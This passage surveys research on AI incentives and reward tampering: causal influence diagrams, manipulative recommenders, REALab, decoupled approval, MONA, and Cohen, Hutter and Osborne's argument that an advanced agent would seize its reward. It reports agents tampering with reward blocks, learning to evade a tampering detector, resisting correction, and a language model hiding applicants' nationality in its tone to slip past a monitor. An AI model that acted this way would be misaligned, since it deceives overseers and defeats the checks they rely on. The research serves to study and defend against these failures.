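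Here $X_d$ is the value that the variable $X$ would have had under some other decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if only $X$ changes to that value. In the first set of numbers, the best policy shows divisive posts and gets clicks on 50% of them. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, the rate would be 20%. The recommender therefore gains 30 percentage points by changing the user's opinions.

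| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary of the model | No | No | No | No |
| Influenced opinions | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | – | No | Yes | Yes |

### Redrawing the utility

The last test detects the incentive that worried the designers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The utility now has arrows from the posts and the model, but none from the influenced opinions. In the example, the model predicts that a moderate user would click on 30% of neutral posts and 20% of divisive ones, so the recommender shows neutral posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted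 clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that the user likes.

This depends on the predictor estimating what the original user would click on. If the designers train it on people who have already read a long series of the system's posts, its predictions will reflect how those posts affected people's opinions. They could avoid this by training it on posts offered one at a time.

Even then, the recommender may change people's opinions by accident. If moderate users clicked on 40% of divisive posts, the redesigned system would show divisive posts and users would become angry. An instrumental control incentive does not cover such side effects. Designers who want to prevent them need another tool, such as the side-effect penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested on gridworlds.

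### What "sound and complete" means

All four tests are sound, meaning that if a variable fails a test, no choice of numbers for that diagram can create the incentive. They are also complete, meaning that if a variable passes, at least one choice of numbers does create it. A better test would therefore have to use information beyond the arrows.

Passing the test does not prove that a particular system has the incentive. If angry users clicked on exactly as many posts of each kind as moderate users, changing users' opinions would gain the recommender nothing, though the diagram would look the same. The 2019 paper suggested that such exact coincidences are rare, by analogy with a theorem on dependence in causal graphs, but didn't prove it for incentives. A bigger problem is that the diagram doesn't show the size of an incentive. One worth an extra click in a million looks the same as one that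 doubles the click rate.

An instrumental control incentive also need not lead to manipulation. If angry users clicked less on everything, the best policy might be to keep people calm. The agent would still have an incentive under the definition, because posts would still influence clicks through their effect on opinions.

Soundness is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the absence of a response incentive means only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable. Other optimal policies may respond to it, and training could produce one of those. Suppose the grade predictor also receives the applicant's gender as an input, and gender is unrelated to grades in this example. The predictor has no incentive to use gender, but a trained network might still use it.

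The theorems cover a single decision, but that decision can be an agent's choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process.

### Comparing designs for safe AI

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses thirteen diagrams to compare ordinary RL and supervised learning with several proposals for safe AI. Two of these proposals, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, sound alike when described in words. In reward modelling, the system learns a reward function from human feedback, and an agent maximises that reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do and infers what they want.

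In the diagram for the cooperative version, the reward depends directly on people's preferences, and the agent never observes the reward. In the diagram for reward modelling, the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, which also depends on what the agent has done. A path therefore leads from the agent's actions through the feedback to its reward, and by the 2021 test, the agent can have an incentive to influence the feedback. The team used similar diagrams to study reward tampering.

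Another set of diagrams is about systems that answer questions. Suppose people ask such a system whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and reward it if its answer turns out to be correct. If investors trust the system, answering "yes" may cause the bankruptcy. In the diagram, the problem is the path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

In 2017, Armstrong had proposed tossing a coin after each question as a remedy. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. Either result breaks the path, because the state of the world doesn't affect the reward after heads, and the answer doesn't affect the state of the world after tails. The system therefore never has both a reason to influence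 events and a way to do so.

### What came from universal artificial intelligence

As in the field where Everitt and Legg had trained, the method takes the agent's goal as given, representing it as a node in the diagram, and assumes that the agent pursues this goal perfectly. The 2019 paper acknowledges that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic. It defends the assumption as a limiting case, as the 2016 paper on self-modification had, and cites Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence in support. It also lists the delusion box and the papers on self-modification among the earlier work on incentives that it aimed to unify.

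Causal influence diagrams build on earlier work. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people make decisions, and Howard had defined the value of information in 1966. Judea Pearl's work on causality supplied the meaning of the arrows and the d-separation rule. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining Pearl's approach with game theory, in diagrams for several agents. Tests for useless observations also existed already. People had used them mainly to speed up the search for a good decision, whereas Everitt and Ortega's group used these tests to predict what a machine would do.

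Ortega came from outside Hutter's circle. In 2010, before he joined DeepMind, he and Daniel Braun had published work that treated an agent's own actions as causal interventions, so he was already familiar with this way of thinking. Joint papers make it hard to tell how much of the method was his.

The approach also reverses one of universal artificial intelligence's main assumptions, that the agent, AIXI, starts out knowing nothing about its environment. A CID assumes that both the agent and the analyst know the set-up. This makes the analysis much easier, but only if the diagram is right.

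### Getting the diagram right

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to supply the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the method as identifying what an agent has an incentive to do once the causal graph is given. The 2021 paper argues that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. This is a good argument for the arrow from the model of opinions to the posts, which is a line of code, but a weaker one for the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about human psychology.

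A diagram that omits an arrow can hide an important incentive. Players of *Super Mario World* have found sequences of button presses that make the game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use such a sequence to rewrite its own score. A diagram that left out this possibility would show no path from the agent's moves to the reward program. Despite its odd result for gravity, value of control is helpful here because it identifies which variables to protect, namely those the agent would exploit if it found a route its designers had missed.

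A diagram can be correct but leave out the point of a design. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with an added safety layer, but the best diagram its author had found fitted the agent without that layer equally well. Diagrams show which variables affect the utility but not the formula, so they may not show a correction term like the one in Armstrong's indifference method. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that drawing such methods as diagrams was "much more difficult than initially expected".

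The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers use causal models to understand agents and their incentives, took up several of these problems. Their papers have extended the tests to several decisions and several agents and have formally defined intention, deception and harm. They also released PyCID, a software library for analysing the diagrams. The group's website gives Everitt as the contact for joining its meetings and lists twelve papers from 2022 to 2024. Everitt is an author of ten of them, and no other former student of Hutter's is an author of any, so by then the work had little connection to ANU, where it began.

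*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is about how to find the decisions and utilities by experiment. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would change how it acts if its actions began to have different effects. For example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't change when the pipe gets wider.

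Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They add a second node for each variable to represent the rule that determines it, such as the probability of slipping or how the mouse chooses. The experimenter changes these rules one at a time and records which others change in response. Under suitable assumptions, the results are enough to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

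For the recommender, this would mean changing how opinions affect clicks, retraining the system and checking whether it picks different posts. That is feasible in a simulation but expensive for a large system, and unethical if it means making real users angry. The experimenter also has to know which variables to measure. An algorithm in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates a later step, building the influence diagram, but it needs the causal graph and information about which variables have value as inputs.

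### Trained systems and drawn utilities

The other main objection is that a trained system may not maximise the utility in the diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* concedes that this utility is "a kind of fiction", since a deployed system often has fixed parameters and no longer receives any reward. The paper argues that the system still acts as if it were maximising the reward from training, so the utility can be used to predict its behaviour. But this prediction can fail if training has produced habits rather than an aim of maximising reward. Predictions based on the universal-agent theorems can fail for the same reason.

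*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a trained RL policy is usually not an agent, because its parameters are frozen. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced another policy in a different environment. This suggests that an incentive in the diagram is best understood as a pressure on what training produces.

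On this reading, a recommender can become manipulative without understanding psychology or planning anything, if polarising posts led to more clicks during training. Conversely, if every training session was too short for opinions to change, the system would never have learned to change them, even though the diagram of its later use contains the path. The diagram should therefore describe the system's training environment. A language model that changes its behaviour when told that its actions have new effects would seem to count as an agent itself, and its incentives may also depend on what it believes about its situation. The 2019 paper had already listed agents' beliefs as something the diagrams leave out.

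Despite these limits, researchers still use the diagrams to state problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Models that capable agents must learn

Critics also doubt that causal methods are practical, because causal models of the real world are hard to learn. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues in response that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned one. A robust agent here is one that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, without retraining. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms in order to make good decisions.

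The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose treating a patient is worth 3 more than not treating after one change to the environment, and 2 less after another. If the agent knows only that the first change happened with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, its best choice switches when $3p = 2(1-p)$, at $p = 0.4$. An observer who sees where the switch happens learns the ratio of the two differences. With enough such mixtures, the observer can work out all the causal relations among the variables that affect the utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has an error that, for small losses, grows in proportion to the loss.

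The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include finely balanced ones in which a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision. The agent must also cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding requirement. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. This excludes the original recommender, whose posts affect clicks by changing opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such cases, because they used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

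Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. They ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and its choice of action involves no randomness.
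- The agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, where $n$ is at least 2, and combinations such as "achieve this or that".
- For every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's policy is enough to work out an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

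For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most about 0.11. With goals of 501 steps, it is at most about 0.03. An agent that fails often must therefore still know its environment well if it can pursue long enough goals. But if $P$ is 0.01, the bound for 51 steps is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not know much about rare events.

To extract the estimate, one offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which it pursues. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, the agent must choose between "the door opens more than $k$ times" and "the door opens at most $k$ times". For $k = 6$, a good agent picks "more than", which has a 65% probability. For $k = 7$, it picks "at most", which has a 62% probability. The switch shows that the lever works about seven times in ten.

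The theorem has a counterpart for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. This agrees with the older idea that short-sighted systems are simpler, though it doesn't show that they are safe.

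Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. The environment was small, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a language model.

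The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Incentive analysis also needs more than the theorem provides. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change at the same time, the transition probabilities generally don't show which affects the other. A model of users extracted from a recommender might therefore predict clicks well without showing which way an arrow in a causal influence diagram should point. Its states would also be unlabelled, so it would have no node called "opinions" unless somebody had described the environment in those terms beforehand.

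*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem beyond fully observed environments, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses a similar question about robust decisions under uncertainty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which other agents act. That use is meant to make agents more capable, whereas Richens and colleagues also hoped that people would make capable agents safer by extracting their world models.

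## Reward tampering, from 2019

Everitt soon applied incentive diagrams to a problem he had studied as a student, an agent that interferes with its own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019; journal version 2021), Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna asked when an agent gains by changing the process that produces its reward, and which designs remove that gain. That process has a program that computes the reward, sensors that supply the program with data, and often a way for a person to update the program.

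### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The reward program has one setting for each kind of object, which can be +1 or −1. Both settings start out wrong, so the program rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Each setting has a tile on the grid, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on its tile. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both settings.

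With two rocks and one diamond on the grid, the rewards per step, once the objects are in place, are as follows.

| What the agent does | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and leaves the settings alone | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user and flips the diamond setting | Two rocks and the diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

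An ordinary RL agent flips the setting and collects everything, which is reward function tampering. Walking around the user is also tampering, because the designers relied on the user being able to correct the program. But if the agent brings in rocks only because the program rewards it for them, it is exploiting a badly specified reward, not tampering, because it has changed neither the program nor the program's data.

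In a second version of the grid, the settings are right, but the reward program receives only a camera picture of the four tiles in the agent's view. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to the picture. It fills the view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. This is tampering with the reward function's inputs, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme case of it. The agent has some reason to keep the picture accurate if it needs the same camera to find its way, but it loses that reason if the reward program has a separate camera.

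These categories depend on what the designers assumed. Nothing in the rules of the grid marks two of the tiles as a reward program, and Everitt and colleagues accept that one can't identify reward function tampering from a Markov decision process alone. Someone has to specify which part of the world computes the reward and which conditions were supposed to hold. That is easy when the reward comes from a file of source code, but much harder when it comes from a person's opinion, which an agent may influence in acceptable or unacceptable ways.

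In a causal influence diagram of the first grid, a path leads from the agent's action through the settings to its later rewards, so tampering with the settings may increase those rewards. It would not increase them if the program already gave the maximum reward everywhere.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The first remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what its plans would lead to and scores the predictions with the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings at that time, an ordinary agent planning at time $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and an agent with Schmidhuber's remedy maximises the second:

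$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the grid, it removes the agent's incentive to flip the diamond setting, because under the original settings, adding the diamond to the two rocks would lower the reward from 2 to 1.

But such an agent may contradict itself over time. If the settings change halfway through, it will push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again. How it behaves before the change depends on whether it takes the change into account.

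If it does, it foresees that after visiting the user it would bring in the diamond and leave the rocks outside. By its current settings, that is worth −1 per step, compared with 2 if it stays uncorrected, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. This agent has a new name, but it is the "realistic" agent from the 2016 paper on self-modification, with the same drawback of protecting a wrong goal as firmly as a right one.

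The alternative agent plans as if its present settings would govern everything it does later. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to detour. In the grid, the shortest way out leads past the user, who corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents. The agent also closely resembles the "ignorant" agent of 2016, which ignored changes to itself. That looked like a defect at the time, but it is useful to a designer who expects to correct the reward function, though the agent still won't protect the function from accidents.

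Both results need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves. For the agent that foresees its own changes, the settings must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to learn something from the user's reaction. Drawing the arrows separated these three conditions, which the 2016 paper had combined in a single assumption.

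Everitt, Kumar and Hutter wrote in a blog post on the same work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, that with a clear design principle "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". That is true only to the extent that the conditions hold, and Everitt and colleagues concede in the paper that they may not fully hold in many settings.

### Learning the goal from people

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. An agent that learns its reward function as it acts can prepare for them. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that if the agent maximises the function while still learning it from a person, it has an incentive to influence that person's feedback. The remedy is to make the learning process "uninfluenceable", so that the agent's actions don't change which reward function it should expect to learn.

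One way to do this is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed, unknown fact that the agent can't alter, and everything the user says as evidence about it. Under conditions like those above, the agent has no incentive to influence the evidence except to make it more informative. In the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way.

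The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how well the user's statements reflect it. The designers have to give it a model of that relationship. They often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this assumption doesn't cover a user whom the agent has deceived or frightened. If the model is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that wants more information could even get it by forcefully interrogating the user.

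The other way avoids having to model the user's honesty. The designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as "walk to the user and stay there", and the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy. It then maximises the predicted function while doing something more useful. In the grid, it predicts that the user would have set the program to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. The prediction requires a good causal model of how people give corrections. The agent will also ignore any correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy, including objections to mistakes that only its actual work reveals.

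Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent learn its goal by one of these methods but plan as if nobody will change the learning method itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

### Beliefs in place of observations

None of this protects the camera. In principle, a reward function with access to everything the agent has done and seen could solve the problem. In the second grid, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up and one to the right and then stops, since those moves deliver the diamond. But a designer who knew the right actions in advance could program them directly.

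Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which Everitt and colleagues develop, are more practical. The reward program uses the beliefs from the agent's world model instead of the camera image, so the agent gains nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to the camera lens.

The problem with time also arises when the agent's model is retrained. Suppose the model expresses 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might express the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward program that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite of what it should. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent any change to its model, including improvements, while an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no such incentive.

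Two further requirements are harder to meet. Observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or the agent's beliefs will contain no information about it. The reward program must also read those beliefs correctly. If it misreads some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states of belief, which again exploits a bad reward function. A neural network's beliefs are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so much of the difficulty shifts to interpreting the network.

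All of these designs remove a reason to tamper, but they don't ensure that the reward is good or stop an agent from tampering by accident. Everitt and colleagues preferred them to blocking access to the reward process because they expected a capable enough agent to get around most defences.

### REALab

The 2019 paper has worked examples but no trained agents. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world that DeepMind researchers built for training agents. The agent collects apples and has no protected reward channel, because all its feedback passes through objects it can pick up, push or throw.

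The usual object is a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. To report a reward of 1, the supervisor's program places the second block one unit from where the first block should be. If the agent pushes the second block four units further, the agent reads 5, but the next report puts the block back. If the agent moves the first block instead, every later reading is wrong. The researchers judge the agent by the true reward, which it never sees, and measure tampering as the difference between the number written and the number read.

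The mathematical model behind this work extends the 2017 corrupt reward MDP by allowing feedback other than reward, such as demonstrations, and by letting the agent ask about actions it hasn't taken.

In one task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. An agent that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples and carried off the blocks, because moving them changed its reward reading by far more than any apple could. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone. In theory, it could have jammed the blocks so that the demonstrator seemed easier to copy, but Kumar and colleagues thought it unclear whether the learning rule would ever lead it to do so.

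### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-part remedy that the platform was built to test. First, a supervisor scores each action for its overall desirability, including its long-term effects, and the agent maximises only the score of its next action. The agent therefore gains nothing by walking across the room to reach the blocks later, but it will still tamper if the blocks are already within reach.

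The second ingredient deals with that case by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose an agent beside the blocks can pick an apple, which the supervisor scores at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. An ordinary learner reads 1 after picking and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. A decoupled learner that takes each action half the time reads an extra 5 on average, whichever action it asks about. It therefore reads an average of 6 for picking and 5 for pushing, which preserves the true difference of 1 between the supervisor's scores.

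The proof is short. With $\delta(s,k)$ for the true score of the action $k$ asked about and $c$ for the corruption, the average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbf{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] = \mathbf{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] + \mathbf{E}[c]\;\mathbf{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]$$

The last term can be split this way only because the agent chose $k$ independently of the action that caused the corruption. The term's second factor is always 0, so the corruption drops out.

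This requires tampering to shift all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the scores of questions about themselves. For example, a system might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. If pushing the block added 10 only to answers about pushing, the agent would read 5 for pushing and 1 for picking, and it would learn to push. But if it pushed only one time in twenty, it would read 0.5 for pushing and keep picking apples. The researchers therefore suspected that the method could still work as long as such actions stay rare.

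They tested it on the apple task with neural networks, running most agents for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
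| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better of the decoupled agents did no worse. Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling, so short-sighted learning seems to matter more here than the paper's title suggests.

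The detector flagged every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The decoupled agents got their approval scores from an unrealistically good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never took. The figures are averages of two runs, and the ordinary agents' tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The results show that ordinary RL tampers in this world and that decoupled approval mostly doesn't, but they don't show how well the method would work with human judgement.

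### Would an advanced agent seize its reward?

Michael Cohen and Hutter came to a much gloomier conclusion with Michael Osborne of Oxford. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
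2. What it has seen fits two ideas of its goal. A high reward may mean that something in the world satisfied us, or it may be that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied us. No observation can refute the second idea.
3. The agent finds it worthwhile to act on the second idea and take control of the reward.
4. It has so many possible actions, for instance through the internet, that some way of doing this exists.
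5. If people try to stop it, it probably wins, because an advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent at any game that can be won.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and a small calculation shows when that step holds. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per time step, and the agent gives only a 10% chance to the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts. Seizing the signal takes one time step, during which the agent earns nothing. After that, the agent gets 1 per time step if the hypothesis is right and goes back to work if it is wrong. With 100 time steps left, working honestly is worth 60 and trying to seize the signal is worth 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 99 × 0.6, or about 63, so the agent tries. With 10 left, the figures are 6 and about 5.8, so it keeps working. The third step therefore requires an agent that plans far ahead, gives the hypothesis a real chance and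 can test it with little loss of reward. If a failed attempt led to a permanent shutdown, the same agent would keep working even with 100 time steps left.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fourth premise fails for a system with a restricted set of actions. A chess program, for example, can't reach the computer that scores it. The fifth premise matters because an agent that wants to keep its reward coming can always use more protection. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that deploying one would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

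The most common reply is that training with rewards doesn't produce an agent that wants reward. Someone playing a video game may understand how the score works and still not want points from cheating. Similarly, a system could form excellent hypotheses about where its reward comes from and use them to pursue something else. Cohen has answered that the system's deeper motives don't matter, because if it works out what success means from the rewards it sees, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward. This is true of such a system, but the critics doubt that training would produce one. Cohen also discussed the question in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

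The way RL systems choose actions gives the critics some support. *Reward Function Design* points out that in many designs the agent judges plans by a learned value function, without consulting the true reward. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they may disagree about a plan unlike anything in training. Seizing the reward channel is usually such a plan, so the learned function may well give it a low value. It may also misjudge other unfamiliar plans, which is a separate danger.

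Cohen and colleagues also look for designs to which the argument may not apply. They discuss myopia, imitation of people, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and give their biggest concerns about each. They argue that approximate versions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which they call assistance games, fail in a similar way.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

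DeepMind pursued the first of those designs with language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, separate reward hacks that take a single step from those in which an early step prepares a later one. Their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", aims only at the second kind. Instead of the total of present and future rewards, a MONA agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

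where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent should learn only long plans that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt's incentive diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent can still have an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer about its current action.

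They compared the method with ordinary RL in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for making the tests correct but not for making them thorough. If the problem is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a number that isn't prime, a program that always answers "no" passes them all. With ordinary RL, the model learned tricks of this kind, because the training credited the tests with the easy success that followed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests.

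In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model trained with ordinary RL did better than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalised it. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA did not.

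The third, a gridworld based on an older example of Armstrong's, is the clearest case of tampering with inputs. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. Pushing in one box honestly earns 0.9 if it takes 10 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both earns 1.7 if it takes 30. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but a short-sighted one did not, because moving a box towards the camera earns no immediate reward.

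Farquhar and colleagues found a result that bears on decoupled approval when they replaced the overseer's estimate with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task. This stops the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent again learned to hide information in its summaries, this time to sway the fixed copy. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks like a good idea, not on what happened after it.

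MONA limits an agent's performance. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol baffled experts, so an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it. MONA also doesn't address problems that take only one step, such as flattery or code that simply lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it on today's systems and recommend trying better monitoring first.

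### Language models and the theory's agent

By then, researchers had begun to look for tampering directly in language models. Farquhar and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, as one demonstration that language models can do this. In November 2025, Anthropic published work on reward hacking in production training. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. But much of what people call reward hacking is not tampering in the 2019 sense. For example, Çağatan and Zhao's small models collected points in the boat race without racing by exploiting defects in the scoring, which they left unchanged.

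The theory's main prediction has held up in experiments where tampering was easy. Ordinary RL agents moved the blocks in REALab and blocked the camera in the gridworld. Shortening the agent's horizon reduced the behaviour, as the diagrams imply. An agent penalised for detected tampering learned to avoid detection, which fits the expectation that defences fail against a capable enough optimiser. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar effect in a different area, where measures against a single bias redirect optimisation pressure. However, researchers designed the tampering experiments to make cheating possible and rewarding, so the results don't show how often it would arise elsewhere. The experiments also tested short-sighted approval, but the case for the 2019 paper's belief-based reward functions and uninfluenceable learning still rests mainly on argument.

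Incentives were a poorer guide to what a particular model would do. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. An agent that maximised its reward would have mentioned it, but the model still didn't, and still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. They think the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality before this training began, and so seldom tried it.

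Current language models fit the theory's idea of an agent only loosely. The 2019 paper assumes an agent that plans for a known objective while it learns in the world. A language model starts with habits from its earlier training, and RL then strengthens whichever attempts received more reward. Even in much simpler learners, the reward alone doesn't determine what the algorithm pursues. Uesato and colleagues found that, with the same feedback, one version of their decoupled Q-learner could converge to tampering and another to honest behaviour. The difference came from a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

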